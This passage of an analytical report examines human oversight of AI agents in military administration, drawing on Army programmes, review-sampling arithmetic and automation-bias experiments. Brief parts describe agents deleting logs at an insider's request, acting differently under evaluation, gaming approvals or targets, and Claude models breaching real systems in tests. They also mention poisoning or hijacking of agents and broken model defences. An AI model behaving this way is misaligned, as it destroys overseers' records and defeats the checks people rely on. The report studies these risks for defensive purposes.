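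In this scenario, the attacker's payments look like a trusted agent's normal work in the log, so a clean log does not prove that nothing is wrong. In another scenario, an insider asks an agent that installs security patches to "clean up the firewall logs" too, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. The guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs and having a person approve any request to delete them. A log should keep what an investigator would need to explain a refused claim, but recording everything can make that information hard to find, because agents produce long, repetitive records.

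Before the agent starts work, the office should find out how long the supplier accepts cancellations. It could place a few orders and try to cancel them after an hour, a day and a week. The office would then know how soon after an order someone has to review it.

A stop rule sets out what will make the office suspend the agent, who may do so at night, and who will do the work while it is suspended. Offices may neglect the last part. If a clerk needs four minutes for each decision, 5,000 decisions a day take 333 hours, or the work of about 42 people. An office that has moved those clerks to other jobs can't suspend the agent for long, whatever its rule allows. It could keep a small team for urgent orders and let other orders wait, provided somebody has decided in advance which orders are urgent.

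The Army wants several of these controls in Project Griffin, a system of AI agents that would respond to intrusions on its part of the Pentagon's network. According to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026), the Army's call for proposals requires adjustable "confidence thresholds" for different levels of response, a "master kill switch" that can stop pending actions at the higher levels within seconds, and an "undo" function. The system must also create or update a service ticket for every action it takes, as Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* reports. These are requirements for a system the Army has not yet fielded. Even if the undo function lifts a mistaken block on a supply office's computer, any orders the office could not send in the meantime will still be late.

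The thresholds will also be hard to set. The Army's existing detection tool, Panoptic Junction, has a success rate of roughly 90 per cent, according to Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, cited by The Vanguard USA. That figure seems to be the share of attacks the tool detects, which does not measure false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 100,000 events on a network are attacks, and that the tool detects 90 of them but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless events. It would then raise 999 false alarms, and an agent that acted on every alarm would block about 11 harmless users for each attacker.

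### Army Cyber Command's procedure

In April 2026 Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, a group of eight to ten soldiers and civilians that builds and trains AI agents. By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" that search the Pentagon's network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026). By October it had planned an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, has described a procedure with roughly five steps for deciding what the agents may do.

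1. The task force gives each agent a human job, such as data engineer or host analyst, and a job qualification record. It trains the agent to the same standard as a person in that job, according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026).
2. The agent practises in a sandbox, a closed environment separate from the live network. The command treats it like a new human operator, who may do very little at first, and lets it into the Army's part of the real network "over time".
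3. The agent carries out a mission while a person watches. When it makes a mistake, it goes back for retraining.
4. Every team of agents checks in daily with a human team, which inspects its work, as MeriTalk (2026) reports. Leaders also meet each day to set the agents' limits, and discuss which risks a person should answer for.
5. A governance board decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised or still needs a person, according to Ceder, who covered Eubank's October remarks for Military Times.

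The board may have existed before the agents did. *Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025) described an AI Governance Board at the command that began by overseeing a document-review tool. In its roadmap at the time, the command expected semi-autonomous agents by 2033. A year later the board was already considering which tasks agents could do alone, so the pace seems to have picked up.

Eubank's October statement that all work is, for now, "safeguarded with a human in the loop" probably means that the command's staff approve the agents' results, or a few important steps, and leave the many small searches in between to the agents. In August he had said that people were "in and on the loop". He also said in October that an agent could do in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months, or about 1,000 hours. Even if checking took a tenth as long as the work, a person would need 100 hours,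 or two and a half weeks, to check those two days of output.

Much of this work is not routine. The task force also helps staff write situation reports, but its agents hunt for intruders and play the attacker in tests of the Army's defences. Eubank said the command is applying them across missions to "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network". That goes well beyond the low-risk tasks recommended in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, although the US National Security Agency helped to write it. A supply office could copy the five steps without accepting as much risk.

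Treating an agent like a recruit has practical advantages. It gives each agent a defined job, and the command already has training standards and qualified people who can judge the work. But a qualification test is better evidence about a person than about a model. Someone who can trace an intrusion can nearly always do it again when the file names are different, while a language model may fail for reasons no examiner thought to test. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. Retraining after a mistake changes the agent, so its earlier record is weaker evidence of how it will perform afterwards.

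The sandbox may also be easier than the real network. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) at the Army's research institute at West Point write that simulators for training defensive agents often assume complete information about the network. On a real network, defenders see only part of what is happening, and often see it late. Task Force Lexington's sandbox may be more realistic. Eubank said in October that none of the task force's agents "have strayed to this point", which is some reassurance that they stay within their limits, but not that their work is correct. He gave no error rate and did not say how many mistakes the daily checks find.

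### What reviewers would catch in 5,000 decisions

An office can estimate what its checks will achieve before it starts. Let *n* be the number of decisions a day, *e* the share that are wrong, *s* the share that people review and *c* the catch rate. Then

uncaught errors = *n* × *e* × (1 − *s* × *c*)

All the numbers in this example are invented. An agent makes 5,000 decisions a day and gets 1 per cent of them, or 50, wrong. Staff review a random 10 per cent of the decisions and notice 60 per cent of the errors in that sample. They therefore catch 6 per cent of all the errors, or 3 of the 50, and miss the other 47.

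Reviewing every case would catch many more errors but take far more staff time. At two minutes a case, 5,000 cases a day would take about 167 hours, which is full-time work for 21 people, and they would still miss 20 errors. The table compares the four grades of authority, on the assumption that the rules for exceptions pick out 500 cases containing 30 of the 50 errors, and that units that receive a notice object to 30 per cent of the wrong orders.

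| Arrangement | Reviewers' time a day | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every case | 167 hours | 30, before they take effect | 20 |
| Approve exceptions only | 17 hours | 18, before they take effect | 32 |
| Delay for veto | None, but units must read the notices | 15, before they take effect | 35 |
| Review a random 10 per cent | 17 hours | 3, afterwards | 47 |

Reviewing the exceptions catches six times as many errors as reviewing a random sample for the same effort. This advantage depends entirely on the assumption that the rules flag the orders that are likely to be wrong. If the rules flag orders no better than chance, reviewers catch only 3 errors, the same as with a random sample. With random checks at these rates, a reviewer finds one error in about five and a half hours of reading, whether the office checks a tenth of the orders or all of them.

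The formula also assumes that the catch rate stays the same however much people have to read. It may well fall when each reviewer has 240 cases a day, so the office should measure it with its own staff instead of assuming 60 per cent.

A random sample is far better at showing that a system is bad than at showing that it is good. If 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error, because the chance that it contains none is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. Reading the sample takes ten hours. If the reviewer recognises only 60 per cent of the errors they read, the chance of noticing at least one drops to about 84 per cent, and the office would need to read about 500 cases to bring it back to 95 per cent.

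If a reviewer who would recognise any mistake finds none in a sample of 300 cases, the office can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, but that still allows nearly 50 wrong decisions a day. Rare mistakes are harder to find. If one decision in 10,000 is disastrous, the agent will make one such decision every two days on average, but a sample of 300 has only a 3 per cent chance of including one. Only limiting what the agent can do, or requiring approval for every case of the dangerous kind, gives much protection against rare disastrous mistakes.

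Sampling can still help people whose cases were not in the sample. Suppose a reviewer finds that the agent refused an allowance because a surname had two spellings. If the log is searchable, the office can find every other refusal with mismatched names and correct those as well.

### When to widen or withdraw authority

A comparison between the agent and the staff it replaces needs to include the cost of their mistakes as well as the error rate, because a system that makes fewer mistakes can still do more damage. Suppose, again with invented figures, that clerks get 2 per cent of the 5,000 daily decisions wrong and the agent only 1 per cent. A clerk's typical mistake costs $40 to fix because a colleague notices it the same day. The agent's typical mistake costs $150 because nobody notices it for a month. The clerks' 100 errors cost $4,000 a day, while the agent's 50 cost $7,500.

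The agent would still be cheaper overall, because the clerks' 333 hours cost about $16,700 at $50 an hour. Leaving aside the price of the software, it would lose that advantage if its average error cost more than about $410. That seems unlikely for hose orders but quite possible for housing allowances, since the sergeant whose claim the agent refused lost $2,800 before a clerk noticed. The office would also keep the savings while she bore the loss until someone corrected it, so an official should not simply subtract her loss from the savings.

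Thresholds are more credible if the office sets them before it has results to defend. It could, for example, agree to suspend the agent whenever a weekly sample of 300 contains seven or more errors. If the true error rate is 1 per cent, chance alone would trigger this rule in about 3 per cent of weeks, or once or twice a year. If the rate rises to 3 per cent, the rule would trigger in about 80 per cent of weeks, so the office would probably find out within a fortnight. These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every error. If they notice only 60 per cent of errors, the weekly chance of triggering the rule at a 3 per cent error rate falls to about 30 per cent.

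A single serious mistake, such as an order for the wrong brake part, should also be enough to suspend that kind of decision until someone has found the cause. Widening the agent's authority should take more evidence than withdrawing it. A sample of 300 cases without an error can make an office confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the office would need about 3,000 such cases, or 100 hours of reading. It should restart the count when the vendor changes the model or the agent gets a new type of work. The reviewed cases should come from ordinary work, and the agent should not be able to tell which ones people will check.

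A civilian programme in Utah shows how staged authority can work. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits it to renewing existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must approve the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which reviewers check a random sample of about 10 per cent. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a stage in between, in which physicians review 1,000 cases after renewal. Counting each class of item separately is a good idea for supply offices too, because ordering hoses well doesn't show that an agent can order brake parts.

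Utah's early results show why an office should not rely on a vendor's own tests. Before the launch, Doctronic's data had its AI matching doctors' decisions in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended in the programme's first five months. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, the live sample was small, and the reviewing physicians worked for the company. But 9 per cent disagreement is much higher than less than 1 per cent. Physicians were still approving every case, so they could stop the renewals they thought wrong. If Utah had accepted the first figure and started by reviewing only a sample, most of those renewals would have gone to the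 pharmacy.

Someone also has to collect the data that thresholds depend on. Three of the ten Pentagon officials whom auditors surveyed about their AI projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project once it was in use, KJZZ reported.

### Judgement in design or judgement in each case

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro argues that human judgement belongs mainly in the design of a system and the limits on it. He thinks last-minute approval is least reliable in combat, where people most want it. His example is a white van that might belong to the enemy or carry civilians. Soldiers must decide quickly from weak signs such as how the van moves and where it has been. If these signs are regular enough to guide a soldier, Santoro argues, engineers could in principle build them into a model. Otherwise, he says, the soldier is relying on intuition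 under stress, which is a poor safeguard. He gives a similar reply to the objection that combat is too unpredictable for a model, saying that a frightened person with a few seconds to decide may do no better.

Santoro would still have people watch the system while it runs, but they would look for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a gradual change in its pattern of decisions, instead of second-guessing each one. One reason to do this is that checking a sample of decisions is better at revealing a faulty system than at stopping single errors. In network defence, another reason is speed. Eubank told reporters that AI now finds weaknesses so fast that ordering people to "patch faster" is "just unrealistic", according to Breaking Defense.

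People can apply their judgement before a fast system acts by approving the rules it will follow. Brian Hermann, who manages cyber programmes at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, has proposed that AI write rules for responding to attacks and that people approve them, at least initially. MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80%* reports his view that the rules might later take effect without approval. In an hour, a person can examine one rule more carefully than 5,000 separate decisions. Letting an AI put its own rules into effect therefore gives it much more authority than letting it apply a rule that someone has read. Hermann said that the Pentagon was not ready for AI to make defensive decisions alone at scale, partly because an adversary might poison or hijack the AI.

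The case for reviewing the system during operation is that its designers can't know everything in advance. Dotterrer and colleagues argue that operators need to understand why a defensive agent acted and judge whether to intervene, because a wrong action can disrupt friendly systems or open a gap for an attacker. They add that good rules depend on experience of using the system, which designers don't have at the start. To show that built-in defences can also fail, they cite research that broke 12 recently published defences for language models, with success rates above 90 per cent. But they don't insist on a person in every loop, and note that AI may make fewer mistakes than people in some stressful situations.

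The disagreement over routine decisions is smaller than it looks. Santoro is writing about lethal force, and he accepts that human oversight can sometimes work as a backstop in lower-stakes settings, where people can see errors and revisit decisions. A supply office usually has hours to do this, and a pay office often has days. His objection also applies mainly to a reviewer who has "no more information than the system itself possesses". A manager who sees the same data as the agent can add little except attention. A mechanic who knows that the truck is going for scrap, or a clerk who can telephone the sergeant to ask how she spells her name, can correct mistakes that the designers did not foresee.

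An office should therefore put most of its effort into the rules, spending limits and access rights, and sample decisions to check whether they work. It should keep individual approval for decisions that are hard to reverse or that take something from a person, and the approver should be someone who can find out things the agent can't. In the example of 5,000 decisions a day, if 100 are refusals of an allowance, reviewers could spend ten minutes on each, which is enough time for a telephone call. This would take about 17 hours of work a day, the same as reading a random 10 per cent of all cases for two minutes each.

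## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

The 60 per cent catch rate in the earlier example was an assumption. Researchers have tested how well people spot machine errors in medicine, law and programming, and in one case with future US Army officers. None of these experiments used military paperwork, so they are better evidence about the conditions in which reviewers miss errors than about how many a particular pay office would miss.

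### Four ways for review to fail

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, a distinction that *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* traces to a 1997 analysis by Parasuraman and Riley. In an error of commission, a pay clerk might confirm an agent's refusal of a housing allowance even though the marriage certificate on the screen shows that the soldier qualifies. In an error of omission, the clerk might never open the file of a soldier whose allowance stopped by accident, because the agent didn't flag it.

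Omissions may be hard to catch even when the reviewer reads the document. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, attributes this to having to recognise what is absent. A reviewer may question an order for forty hoses but approve one that lacks the clamps, because it looks complete.

Algorithm aversion often begins when people see an algorithm make a mistake. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* cites work by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people lost confidence this way even though the algorithm outperformed humans. A clerk who once saw the agent confuse two sergeants might start retyping every record by hand and add new errors. Overruling a good system can also be dangerous. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that US Navy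 F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because correcting the computer makes a crash more likely.

Approval fatigue comes from the number of requests. A manager who has approved 180 orders since breakfast may approve the next one without reading it, even without much faith in the agent. Fatigue can pass overnight, but loss of skill builds up over years. A clerk who hasn't worked out a travel claim by hand since 2024 may not notice that the agent is using an old mileage rate, and a clerk who arrived after the agent may never have learned to work out a claim.

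### The West Point experiment

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could verify the answer by eye.

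Each cadet gave a first answer, then usually received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change the answer. In some rounds, cadets received no advice and could not revise their answers. The screen described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still going through both. Kahn and colleagues randomised the adviser, the description and whether the advice was right.

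The comparison group was 702 members of the public, all 25 or younger with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. They came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024).

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
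| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of those trials | 3.9% (20) | 9.0% (143) |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of those trials | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) |
| Predicted rate of switching to wrong advice, from wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent look low because Kahn and colleagues divided by all the easier trials with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. Their statistical model used only the 870 trials with wrong advice, which about doubles the rates. If exactly half of the cadets' 516 trials had wrong advice, for example, 20 errors in 258 trials would be a rate of 7.8 per cent. The model's estimate of 8.3 per cent also adjusts for differences such as age, sex and trust in AI.

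The figures for rejecting correct advice are much harder to interpret. The 229 rejections probably include everyone who did not switch, even cadets who already had the right answer and saw the AI agree. Otherwise, if the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials, they turned down good advice almost nine times in ten. Kahn and colleagues describe filtering for advice that contradicted the first answer, but this seems to have removed few trials. The table counts 516, and there would have been only about 524 in total if 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions. They also accept that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that algorithm aversion is common.

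For the same reason, the 8.3 per cent figure does not mean that the cadets caught nearly 92 per cent of the AI's errors. A cadet who misidentified the plane, saw the AI make the same mistake and kept the answer apparently counts as having rejected wrong advice. Among cadets who started with the right answer, the share who were misled must therefore be higher than 8.3 per cent.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Whether it was described as an AI or a person made little difference to them. Neither distinction had much effect on the public group. The cadets' response to the testing description is useful if the description is accurate. An office that tells its clerks an agent has passed extensive tests should expect them to challenge it less, so the tests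 should resemble the office's own work.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets harder to mislead, but they did not test this. In their model, being at West Point predicted who would resist wrong advice, but knowing more about AI and being more accurate during practice did not. The public group also scored only 52 per cent during practice on a question with two possible answers, little better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

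The older nine-country experiment suggests that a little knowledge of AI may make matters worse by increasing reliance on it. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI switched to its answer 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a middling background and 16 per cent for those with the most. These estimates combine right and wrong advice, so they don't measure how often people accepted the AI's errors. Still, a one-hour course could plausibly make a wary clerk more likely to adopt the AI's answer.

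The cadets were volunteers from one course, not experienced supply sergeants, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short for fatigue to set in. The public group had done the task three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The design could not reveal errors of omission, because people who received no advice had no chance to reconsider.

Paperwork also differs from the experiment in two ways that probably make it harder to review. The cadets had to answer before they saw the AI's advice, whereas a clerk usually sees the agent's decision first. The AI in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, so attentive cadets had reason to be suspicious. If an agent is wrong once in a hundred cases, a clerk can work all morning without seeing an error.

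### Rare errors among correct work

Even experts can become less careful after a run of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists were accurate in 79.7 per cent of cases when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Checking a part number takes less interpretation than reading a mammogram, and the drop might be smaller where the reviewer can look up the answer.

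People miss rare things even when no machine is advising them. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10 per cent of the pictures showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1 per cent of those pictures, although they knew the proportion in advance. This is the "prevalence effect": people who seldom see a positive case become more inclined to answer no.

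Combining the judgements of up to seven students by majority vote slightly raised the miss rate, because most of them tended towards the same answer. Even if three reviewers judged independently and each caught 49 per cent of errors, a majority vote would catch about 48 per cent. An office could instead stop an order whenever any one reviewer objects, which would catch more errors but also hold up more good orders.

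Reviewers often don't realise that they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people oversee a coding agent through six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed 28 of 71 such faults (39 per cent). After 79 per cent of the misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a supervisor would learn very little by asking reviewers how sure they are.

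Time spent on a task was a better guide to whether participants caught the hidden fault. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though they must have spent some of the extra time on the repair. Those who found the faults also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading.

An obvious failure seems to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When a task with a hidden fault came right after one whose checks had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 faults. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second result comes from only six people, so attention may fade more slowly than it suggests. If the pattern holds, a clerk who has just caught the agent ordering forty hoses for four trucks will read the next order carefully but may skim the one after that.

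Sending only doubtful cases to a person may help less than it should. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's suggestions on low-confidence questions, where human judgement should be most useful. They adopted the suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. An agent that flags a claim as uncertain but still displays its answer could sway the reviewer in the same way.

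A test in law was more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave 66 law students real debt-collection cases from Los Angeles, with files of about 55 pages each. The students checked seven requirements, such as whether the debt was too old to sue over. Some worked alone, and others saw an AI's recommendations with links to the supporting passages. The AI improved average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time for each requirement by 25.9 per cent. Students with the AI's help caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that students working alone had avoided.

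The gains were largest when someone had to search many pages for a particular fact. Confirming a date on page 31 is quicker than finding it, and much military paperwork involves this kind of search. A link to the marriage certificate would help a pay clerk more than a paragraph of the agent's reasoning. However, Worledge and colleagues did not test the AI without its links, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from them.

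### The argument that oversight wears people down

Most of these experiments last a few hours at most. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) consider what happens over months and years. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents weakens the attention and skills that supervision needs. Their argument has several steps, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

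| Step in the argument | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Agents produce more steps and text than a person can follow | Analysis of how agents work, and accounts from users and developers |
| Constant requests for approval make people stop reading them | Self-reports, vendors' documents and a study of boredom among people supervising unmanned vehicles |
| People accept wrong suggestions, especially if they see them before forming a view | Experiments with AI advice |
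| Long use of automation erodes skill | An observational study of colonoscopy, early laboratory work on essay writing, and analogy with older automation |
| Agents trained on careless approvals learn to produce work that is easy to approve | Reasoning from related findings about AI training; nobody has tested the whole loop |

Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, the operator gets less practice and knows less about what it is doing, but still has to step in when something unusual happens. The analogy fits a supply office fairly well. Clerks who handle only the orders that the agent can't process will get the hardest cases without the easy ones that used to teach them the work.

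It is plausible but unproven that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at it. No study has followed the same reviewers for a year and measured whether they catch fewer errors at the end. The evidence that people accept bad advice is much stronger, but they can do that on their first day, without losing any skill.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions and asks the user to authorise them, often in the middle of a long plan. This difference makes the task harder, but people might still learn it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28 per cent of the hidden faults in the first round and, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, 51 per cent in the second. Yet people who regularly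 used AI agents did no better than those who didn't. Perhaps using an agent teaches people little about its errors unless somebody shows them what they missed. Practice with the tasks could also explain the improvement between rounds.

### What might help reviewers

Reviewers can write down their own answer before they see the agent's, so that its answer doesn't influence theirs. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this and cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that making people think first can reduce overreliance, although users may dislike it. They give no effect size. Everyone in the West Point experiment answered first, so it can't show what difference this made.

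Having clerks decide each case before they see the agent's decision takes longer. If a clerk needs four minutes to decide a case from scratch and two to check the agent's decision, 500 cases a day would take at least 33 hours of work instead of 17. An office could reserve the method for decisions that take money from a soldier, or for a small part of its random sample.

Planted errors are cases with known mistakes that a supervisor slips into the queue. Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The best evidence on their effect comes from a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, in which 290 people labelled blood-cell images on a commercial platform. One in five of the ordinary images showed a cancerous cell. People also labelled test images, mixed in with the ordinary ones, and received immediate feedback on those. When one in five test images also showed a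 cancerous cell, people missed roughly 35 to 40 per cent of the cancerous cells among the ordinary images. When half of the test images did, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

A further change had a larger effect. Epping and colleagues asked some participants for a probability instead of a yes or no, averaged nine answers for each image and used the test images to correct for people's tendency to guess too low. With one in five test images positive, this reduced the group's miss rate from 28 per cent to about 9 per cent, while false alarms rose to only around 3 per cent. Having nine clerks check each routine order would be impractical, but a single reviewer could mark orders as "probably fine" or "not sure", and a supervisor could recheck the doubtful ones.

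Planted errors also let an office measure its catch rate. Suppose a reviewer reads 240 cases a day, two or three of which contain real errors, and a supervisor adds 12 planted errors. After 20 working days, the reviewer would have seen 240 planted errors, enough to estimate a catch rate of 60 per cent to within about 6 percentage points. The planted cases have to resemble the mistakes the agent makes, and the software must stop them from taking effect if the reviewer approves them.

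Rotation and regular practice without the system are sensible precautions, but their effect on catching an agent's errors is unknown. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both, based on research into attention and automation, but give no effect sizes. Practice could also help the Army or the Defense Logistics Agency measure how often clerks make errors. If clerks processed a random set of claims by hand one day a month, the office would learn their error rate, which it needs for a fair comparison with the agent.

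Better displays may make reviewers faster without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the display people used to check an agent's work so that it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors more quickly and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, so a manager who judged the new display by speed and staff satisfaction would overrate it.

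Reviewers can become more likely to accept an AI's errors when rejecting them takes extra work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. When they had to correct the errors they flagged, they became less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A form that lets a clerk approve an order with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it could have the same effect, though many offices would consider it normal. It would be better to let the clerk reject with one click too, and have someone else make the correction.

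In the same experiment, people sceptical of AI detected more errors than those who favoured automation. Telling staff that the agent makes mistakes may make them somewhat more sceptical. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which a warning made non-experts less likely to take on an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. A warning is easy to give, but clerks who see the same one every morning will probably stop noticing it.

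### Low stakes and high volume

Reviewers have less reason to look closely at routine decisions. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) illustrates this with a financial summary. Checking every line takes 27 minutes, and an error that gets through loses ten hours, so a full check saves time only if the chance of an error is above 4.5 per cent. If a missed error lost only one hour, the threshold would be 45 per cent. By this reasoning, a clerk who skims a $40 hose order is behaving sensibly. But the clerk sees only one cheap mistake, and the office may be paying for the same mistake 50 times a day.

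People seem to follow this logic intuitively. Users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said they checked less when a task mattered little, when they were in a hurry or when the AI had been doing well. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people grew more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose. Both findings suggest that automation bias will be a bigger problem than algorithm aversion in a supply office, at least until the agent makes a memorable mistake.

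The Los Angeles court shows that a heavy caseload can lead reviewers to miss errors even without AI. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each debt case, and the court handles as many as 30,000 requests a year. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 requests and found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, all of which the court had granted. The law students who worked without AI rejected 73 per cent of the seriously defective cases they saw. They were newer to the work than the attorneys, but had up to ten minutes a case and an explicit checklist. The comparison rests on small numbers, but it suggests that time and a good checklist may matter as much as expertise.

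Some features of routine work should make errors easier to catch. A claim often has a definite right answer, the reviewer may know the unit, and there is usually time to phone someone. *For the record* cites a study of medical notes drafted by speech-recognition software, in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. But those errors were common, so reviewers knew to expect them. In separate simulations, clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft.

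Review in a large, low-stakes queue is probably weaker than in most of these studies. Errors are rarer and the time per case is shorter than in the experiments, and the working day is longer than any of them lasted. So 60 per cent is an optimistic guess for the share of errors caught by a clerk who reads 240 nearly perfect cases a day at two minutes each. If the true figure were 40 per cent, about what the coding participants managed, reviewers would still need 167 hours to check all 5,000 of the agent's daily decisions, and they would miss 30 of the 50 errors instead of 20.

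## How delegated decisions go wrong and how it shows

An error that gets past a reviewer may go unnoticed until a mechanic finds a part missing or a soldier finds a mistake in their pay. Few failures of AI in military administration are public. The chief AI officer for Army Intelligence admitted that the Army had deployed AI with the wrong approach, but he gave no details.

In late February 2025 the Pentagon gave its offices about a week to take down web content that promoted diversity programmes. Pages about the baseball player Jackie Robinson's Army service and the Navajo code talkers of the Second World War disappeared. Photographs of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, ended up on a list for deletion, apparently because of the word "gay". Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, attributed some of the mistaken removals to AI tools and other software.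 The department does not appear to have explained how the tools worked or how many pages they wrongly removed.

Journalists and members of the public noticed the missing pages within weeks because anyone could look for them, and the Pentagon put many of them back. If an agent drops a line from a personnel file, the public can't catch the error because it can't see the file.

### Old records and blank fields

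An agent can apply every rule correctly and still decide wrongly because a record is out of date. Suppose a unit counts 40 hoses on Monday evening and uses eight a day, and the agent's rule is to reorder when fewer than ten are left. By Friday evening eight are left, so the agent should place an order. But if nobody has reported since Monday, the record still shows 40, so the agent orders nothing and the unit runs out on Saturday.

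Blank fields can do more harm than old numbers. A unit that loses its connection stops reporting what it uses. A badly designed program may treat the blank as zero demand and cut the next delivery to the unit in the most trouble.

The early signs are small. A parcel sits uncollected because the unit has moved, or the same part arrives twice. A stock figure that hasn't changed for three weeks is also suspicious, since real stock goes up and down. The storekeeper, the mechanic and the driver will notice these signs long before headquarters does, so they need an easy way to report them. Their reports also have to get into the record, which the analyst's remark about the Minab school never did.

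An office can limit the damage from outdated records by giving each kind of record a maximum age. A hose count might expire after two days, while a soldier's date of birth would never expire. When a record has expired or a field is blank, the agent should pass the case to a person instead of guessing.

Agents may also explain away evidence that a record is wrong. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese account of the company's first analysis, the models were told in their test instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In one test a real website had the same name as the invented target. Anthropic suspected "motivated reasoning", a tendency to interpret contrary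 evidence in a way that preserves an initial assumption. An ordering agent whose records place a unit at its home base in Germany might similarly dismiss the unit's requests for desert air filters as typing errors.

### A target met while its purpose is missed

A manager who wants a faster help desk may tell an agent to close every request within a day. The quickest way to do that, which people also use, is to send the soldier a link to the policy and mark the request as closed. A measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

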